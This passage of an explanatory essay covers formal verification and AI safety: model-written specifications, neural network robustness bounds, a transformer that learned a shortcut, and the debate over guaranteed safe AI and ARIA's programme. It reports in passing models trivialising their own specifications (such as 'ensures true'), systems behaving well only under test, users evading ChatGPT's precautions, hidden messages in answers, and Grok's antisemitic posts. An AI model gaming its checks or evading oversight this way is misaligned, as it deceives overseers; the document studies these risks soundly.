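In the vericoding experiments, the model could not change the specification, so the verifier checked its code against a fixed target. A model that also writes the specification can make its own task easier. Bursuc and colleagues had a similar problem when they used models to translate specifications from one language to another. They had a second model look for translations that made verification trivial, for example by replacing a complicated requirement with `ensures true`, which every program satisfies. When they inspected a sample by hand, they still found a few specifications with trivial solutions. Some came from careless translation and others from incomplete specifications that people had written.

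A model can also misunderstand a requirement in a way that doesn't make its task easier. Suppose a shop offers a discount on orders over 100 euros, and the model takes this to include orders of exactly 100. It writes `total ≥ 100` in both the program and the specification, and the proof succeeds. If two people had written them separately, they might have disagreed, which would have exposed the mistake. When one model writes both, the proof shows only that the model interpreted the rule the same way each time.

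Some benchmarks now include writing the specification. *VerifyThisBench* (2025) starts from a description in English and requires a specification, a program and a proof. A verifier alone can't grade this task, because it would accept a correct proof that the program meets a weak specification.

It helps if the specification comes from a source other than the model that writes the code. Anthropic and Theorem used existing tests for the libraries and a public standard for zlib. Where Bursuc and colleagues had unit tests, they hid them from the model and ran them after the proof had passed. New software may have no such source, in which case a person has to say what it is meant to do. GitHub Next's *PDD Kit* (2026), a prototype built with Microsoft Research, is designed for this case. A team agrees on what the software should do and signs off on it, an agent writes the code with a proof that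 Verus checks, and tests cover whatever the proof can't. The team no longer reads every line of code but spends longer on the plan, and the proof won't catch a mistake in the plan that everyone approved.

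## Verifying learned systems, and the proposals for provably safe AI

A language model can write code that comes with a proof, but some AI systems produce no separate program to check. A neural network that labels photographs, for example, is a learned system, meaning that its behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that somebody wrote. The network is still a long calculation made of additions, multiplications and comparisons, so people can prove theorems about it.

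### Bounds on a network's output

A common theorem to aim for is local robustness, which means that small changes to an input do not change the network's answer. If `x` is a photograph and `ε` is the largest change allowed, the specification is:

`for every x', if distance(x, x') ≤ ε, then label(x') = label(x)`

The distance might be the largest change in the brightness of any one pixel. The formula covers far more photographs than anyone could test, but it does not require the label to be right. If a network mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, a proof of robustness shows that it makes the same mistake on every nearby photograph. The proof also does not cover photographs further away, such as one of the same sign from another angle.

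One way to prove robustness is to work out how high and how low each number inside the network can go. For example, a neuron might compute `y = max(0, 2a − b)`, where `a` lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and `b` between 0.1 and 0.3. The lowest value of `2a − b` is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, and the highest is 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1. Both are positive, so taking the maximum with 0 changes nothing and `y` lies between 0.5 and 1.1. A verifier repeats this for each neuron, layer by layer, until it has bounds on the final scores.

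These bounds are always correct but can be too loose to use. Suppose a second neuron computes `z = max(0, a)`, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the network answers "yes" when `y − z` is at least 0. The bounds alone allow `y − z` to be as low as 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, so the proof fails. The answer is in fact always "yes", because `y − z` equals `a − b`, which is never below 0.1. The method misses this because it doesn't track that both neurons depend on the same `a`. If the verifier splits the range of `a` at 0.5 and treats each half separately, the lower bounds on `y − z` rise to 0 and 0.1, and the proof succeeds. But each further input it splits doubles the number of cases, and even a small image has hundreds of inputs.

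Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains a widely used testing tool, says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too big for verification tools. He adds that computers round their numbers, so a proof that assumes exact numbers may not apply to the network that actually runs. In the example above, one bound is exactly 0, so a verifier that allowed for any rounding would have to split the range again.

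It also matters whether an engineer can write down what the inputs mean. A network that helps aircraft avoid collisions might receive the distance to another aircraft, its direction and both speeds. An engineer can require that the network never advise a left turn when the other aircraft is close on the left. This requirement covers a whole class of situations, whereas robustness covers only inputs close to one example. For a chatbot, the corresponding requirement might be that it never gives harmful advice. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) explains why nobody can yet write that as a formula. Whether advice does harm depends on facts about the world that the text doesn't contain. One could instead forbid advice that the system "believes" to be harmful, but that requires a reliable way to read beliefs out of a network. People also disagree about borderline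 cases of harm.

### A network that learned a shortcut

Even with an exact specification, training can produce a network that follows some other rule. Zhang, Tigges, Ringer and colleagues (2024) looked for such cases in *Transformer-Based Models Are Not Yet Perfect At Learning to Emulate Structural Recursion*. A structurally recursive function processes a structure by calling itself on smaller parts of it, as the list-reversing function `rev` does.

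One of their tasks was to add one to a binary number. If the last digit is 0, it becomes 1. If it is 1, it becomes 0 and the function applies itself to the digits before it, so 1011 becomes 1100. The researchers trained small transformers, the kind of network behind language models, on numbers starting at 1 and going as high as 131,072. The training data contained only inputs and correct outputs, not the rule, and the networks reached nearly perfect accuracy in training.

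To find out how a network did this, the researchers interfered while it was writing its answer. The network could still finish correctly after they changed digits it had already written, but when they changed its information about position, it started the final run of digits in the wrong place. They concluded that the network found where the carrying stops, copied everything before that point, wrote a 1 and filled the remaining places with zeros. This non-recursive procedure gives the right answer for 1011.

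The shortcut fails on numbers that are all ones. The number 111 has no 0 to turn into a 1, and the correct answer, 1000, is one digit longer. Networks that wrote digits in the usual order got every such case wrong. In 91% of these failures the answer was one zero short, and so half the correct value. (*Can Transformers Learn to Solve Problems Recursively?* (Zhang, Tigges and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version, instead describes the 91% as the share of failures that the researchers could predict.) Only one of the 524,288 binary numbers with exactly 20 digits is all ones, so a random test of a thousand would almost certainly miss it, but an attempt to prove the network correct for all 20-digit numbers could not have succeeded.

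Adding extra copies of the rare cases to the training data helped considerably, but the researchers knew which cases to add only because they had already worked out the shortcut. They also note that one can construct a transformer that does the task correctly up to any fixed length, so the network could represent a correct solution, but training didn't find it.

Their other task was to list the contents of a tree, a structure in which each item can have a left and a right branch. If `a` is at the top with `c` on its left and `t` on its right, one order gives a, c, t and another gives c, a, t. The networks learned the first order, which only requires copying the letters from left to right and ignoring the brackets in the input. They failed completely on the second, which can't be produced by copying the letters in sequence.

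The researchers also gave GPT-4 ten worked examples of adding one. Its first answer was right in 0% to 45% of cases, depending on how they presented the examples. That figure is out of date, since current models prove hard theorems. The experiment with small networks is more relevant today, because it showed that a network can be nearly perfectly accurate and still have learned a wrong rule.

Some researchers want to build this kind of knowledge into proofs. In Filan (2025), *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross, who has worked on verified encryption code and on Coq, discusses proofs that use an understanding of a network's workings to avoid checking every input separately. The certifying approach instead checks each answer and needs no theory of the network. For example, to test whether binary 1000 is the successor of 111, one can subtract 1 from 1000 and see whether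 the result is 111.

Both options came up in Ringer's 2023 interview on The Gradient Podcast. The episode outline lists the verification of input-output behaviour, how much a model's internals matter, and levels of verification for systems in use, but it doesn't include Ringer's answers.

### The argument for guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious proposals would extend this kind of checking to what an AI system does in the world. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) call this the only path that guarantees safe and controlled artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as people at most tasks). Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, call the family of such proposals "guaranteed safe AI".

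Dalrymple and colleagues begin with the limits of testing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, yet users got around its precautions within a day. A system might also behave well only when it detects a test. They conclude that developers of dangerous systems should have to give a quantitative safety guarantee, as builders of aircraft and nuclear plants do.

Such a guarantee has three parts. A world model describes mathematically what the system's actions would cause, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier establishes that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Suppose an AI system controls the heater of a chemical tank that must stay below 100 degrees, and in the world model each minute of heating adds between 1 and 3 degrees. From 60 degrees, ten minutes of heating can reach 90 at most, so the verifier accepts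 that plan. Fifteen minutes could reach 105, so the verifier rejects it, even though the tank might reach only 75.

A model like this one is a sound overapproximation, meaning it allows for everything that can happen and some things that can't. The bounds on a neuron work the same way. Ammann (2025) relies heavily on this idea in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, arguing that a world model doesn't have to predict exactly what will happen as long as it never rules out something that can.

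The guarantee weakens if the world model might be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most `p` at each step, a plan proved safe for `n` steps is safe in reality with probability at least `(1 − p)ⁿ`. If `p` is one in a thousand, this lower bound is about 99% for 10 steps but only 37% for 1,000. Ammann therefore suggests guarantees over short periods. In one design, a capable controller runs the system as long as the verifier can show that a simpler backup controller could still bring it back to safety. The backup takes over if that is about to stop being true.

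### Objections and replies

Most of these proposals don't try to prove anything about a large model's weights, so Hatfield-Dodds's point about the size of neural networks does not defeat them. Ammann largely agrees with him that the weights are intractable. In a comment on Ammann's post, Omohundro describes a "gatekeeper" between the AI system and the world. The system must submit a proof with each proposed action, and the gatekeeper allows the action only if the proof passes its check.

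His objection to world models is harder to answer. He says that a world model only moves the problem, because someone then has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather list the dangers directly and examine each one. Ammann replies that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least lets others inspect them. This is an advantage, but assumptions that have been inspected can still be false. Ammann would also monitor the running system and switch to a safer mode when the data depart from the model's predictions. A commenter, apparently Hatfield-Dodds, thinks monitoring is an excellent idea but would be pointless if anyone had a guarantee. Monitoring would still be useful in that case, because the guarantee is only relative to the model and monitoring tests the model.

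Much of the dispute has been about machines that synthesise DNA. Hatfield-Dodds says it would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology" for these machines to verify that a sequence is safe for humans. Omohundro answers that he and Tegmark never proposed this. Under their proposal, a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the machine would have to prove only that it makes nothing else. An engineer can specify that requirement, but the board must then make the biological judgement. However, Dalrymple and colleagues, including Omohundro, also describe an AI system that verifies whether the risk from a given sequence stays below a set bound, and Hatfield-Dodds's objection applies fully to that system.

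Another critic, Andrew Dickson, argues that predicting whether a virus is dangerous would require simulating an entire human body, molecule by molecule. Ammann replies that it is enough to check whether any of the virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell, by modelling a tiny patch of the cell's surface. If none could, the virus can't infect people. The test would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, which Ammann accepts for the sake of caution. It would also miss sequences that do harm without infecting anyone, such as those for making toxins, though Dalrymple and colleagues want their specification to cover toxic substances. Ammann grants that the full scheme is beyond current capabilities.

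Ammann also answers the objection that a buyer can't know from a proof about a machine whether the machine in front of them is the one in the proof. Cryptographic methods can tie a proof to a particular system, but only if one can trust that the hardware hasn't been tampered with, so the hardware becomes part of the trusted base.

Human behaviour poses the greatest difficulty. Ammann doesn't consider guaranteed safe AI a promising way to build safe chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain, but recommends it for electrical grids, supply chains and research processes. The commenter who is apparently Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates cite closed domains like these to argue that guarantees are feasible, but cite current and near-future AI in general to argue that they are necessary. He seems to be right about the argument as a whole, though he acknowledges that different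 people often make its two halves. Ammann answers that securing critical infrastructure would limit the damage a hostile person or AI system could do. That is a good reason to do the work, but a smaller claim than Tegmark and Omohundro's "only path".

A capable system might also hide a message or a manipulation in an otherwise correct answer. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The system could then only give that answer or decline, so its choice would convey at most one bit of information. This would work for sorting a list of numbers but not for writing a letter. Another commenter asks what fraction of economically valuable work has unique, verifiable answers.

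Hatfield-Dodds also objects that replacing general AI with verified tools would leave some risks in place, because he expects machine learning to keep outperforming explicit software at some tasks. He also thinks a tool is easy to turn into an agent, since a user can repeatedly ask it for the best next action and carry out the answer. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) is more hopeful about verified software. He would use powerful networks to write verified code and then deploy the code in place of the network. He conjectures that as networks become more intelligent, a larger share of their knowledge can be extracted this way. If he is right, machine learning would outperform explicit software at fewer tasks over time, but the successes so far are in programming, where specifications are easiest to write.

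The largest public programme in this area has also moved towards software. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple launched. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that frontier AI had advanced so quickly that the agency would no longer fund specialised AI systems to use the programme's tools, and would instead expand the tools themselves. ARIA has cancelled the part of the programme meant to develop a general-purpose workflow, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. The programme now focuses on mathematical tools and cybersecurity, and its director is now Ammann, who wrote the revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA says its conviction in the original vision is unchanged, though cybersecurity is the application that the critics found most plausible.

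People who fear AI most do not necessarily want proofs either. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that warns about superintelligence, answers "No". It argues that proving how an AI system will behave in the real world is probably impossible even in principle, because people may be wrong about how the world works.

### Ringer on AI safety and accountability

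Ringer is not known to have responded publicly to guaranteed safe AI or to ARIA's programme. The Gradient interview moves from AI safety to problems with talking about "intelligence" and the difficulty of grounded conversations about what AI systems can do, but the outline again lists only the topics.

Ringer co-authored a 2025 position paper against AGI as the goal of AI research. The paper argues that the term is so contested that people can appear to share a goal when they don't, and that researchers should set more specific goals. It isn't about verification, but one can infer from it a difficulty for anyone who promises provably safe AGI. Verification requires a definite property to prove, and people can agree on the words "safe" and "general" without meaning the same thing by them.

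Ringer commented on a learned system's failure in July 2025, after Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages for hours. Harwell and Tiku report in the Washington Post article *Grok's Nazi tirade sparks debate* that Ringer suspected an early release of the new version, Grok 4, but couldn't be sure because xAI had said so little. Ringer said that in a reasonable world Musk would have to "take responsibility for this and explain what actually happened", but expected a superficial fix. They also decided not to use Grok in their work because they could not justify spending money on a model that had just spread genocidal rhetoric about their ethnic group.

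*xAI will "Stick a band aid" on Grok chatbot* (Harwell, 2025), a notice from Ringer's department, reports more of what Ringer told other reporters about the technical side. Ringer said that editing the chatbot's instructions might improve its behaviour a little but would not fix all its problems. They also suggested that when a user asks Grok whom it supports in a conflict, it may treat this as a question about whom xAI's leadership supports. Ringer did not mention formal verification in any of these remarks. They asked for an explanation from the company and for someone to take responsibility, both of which are possible without a formal definition of hate speech.
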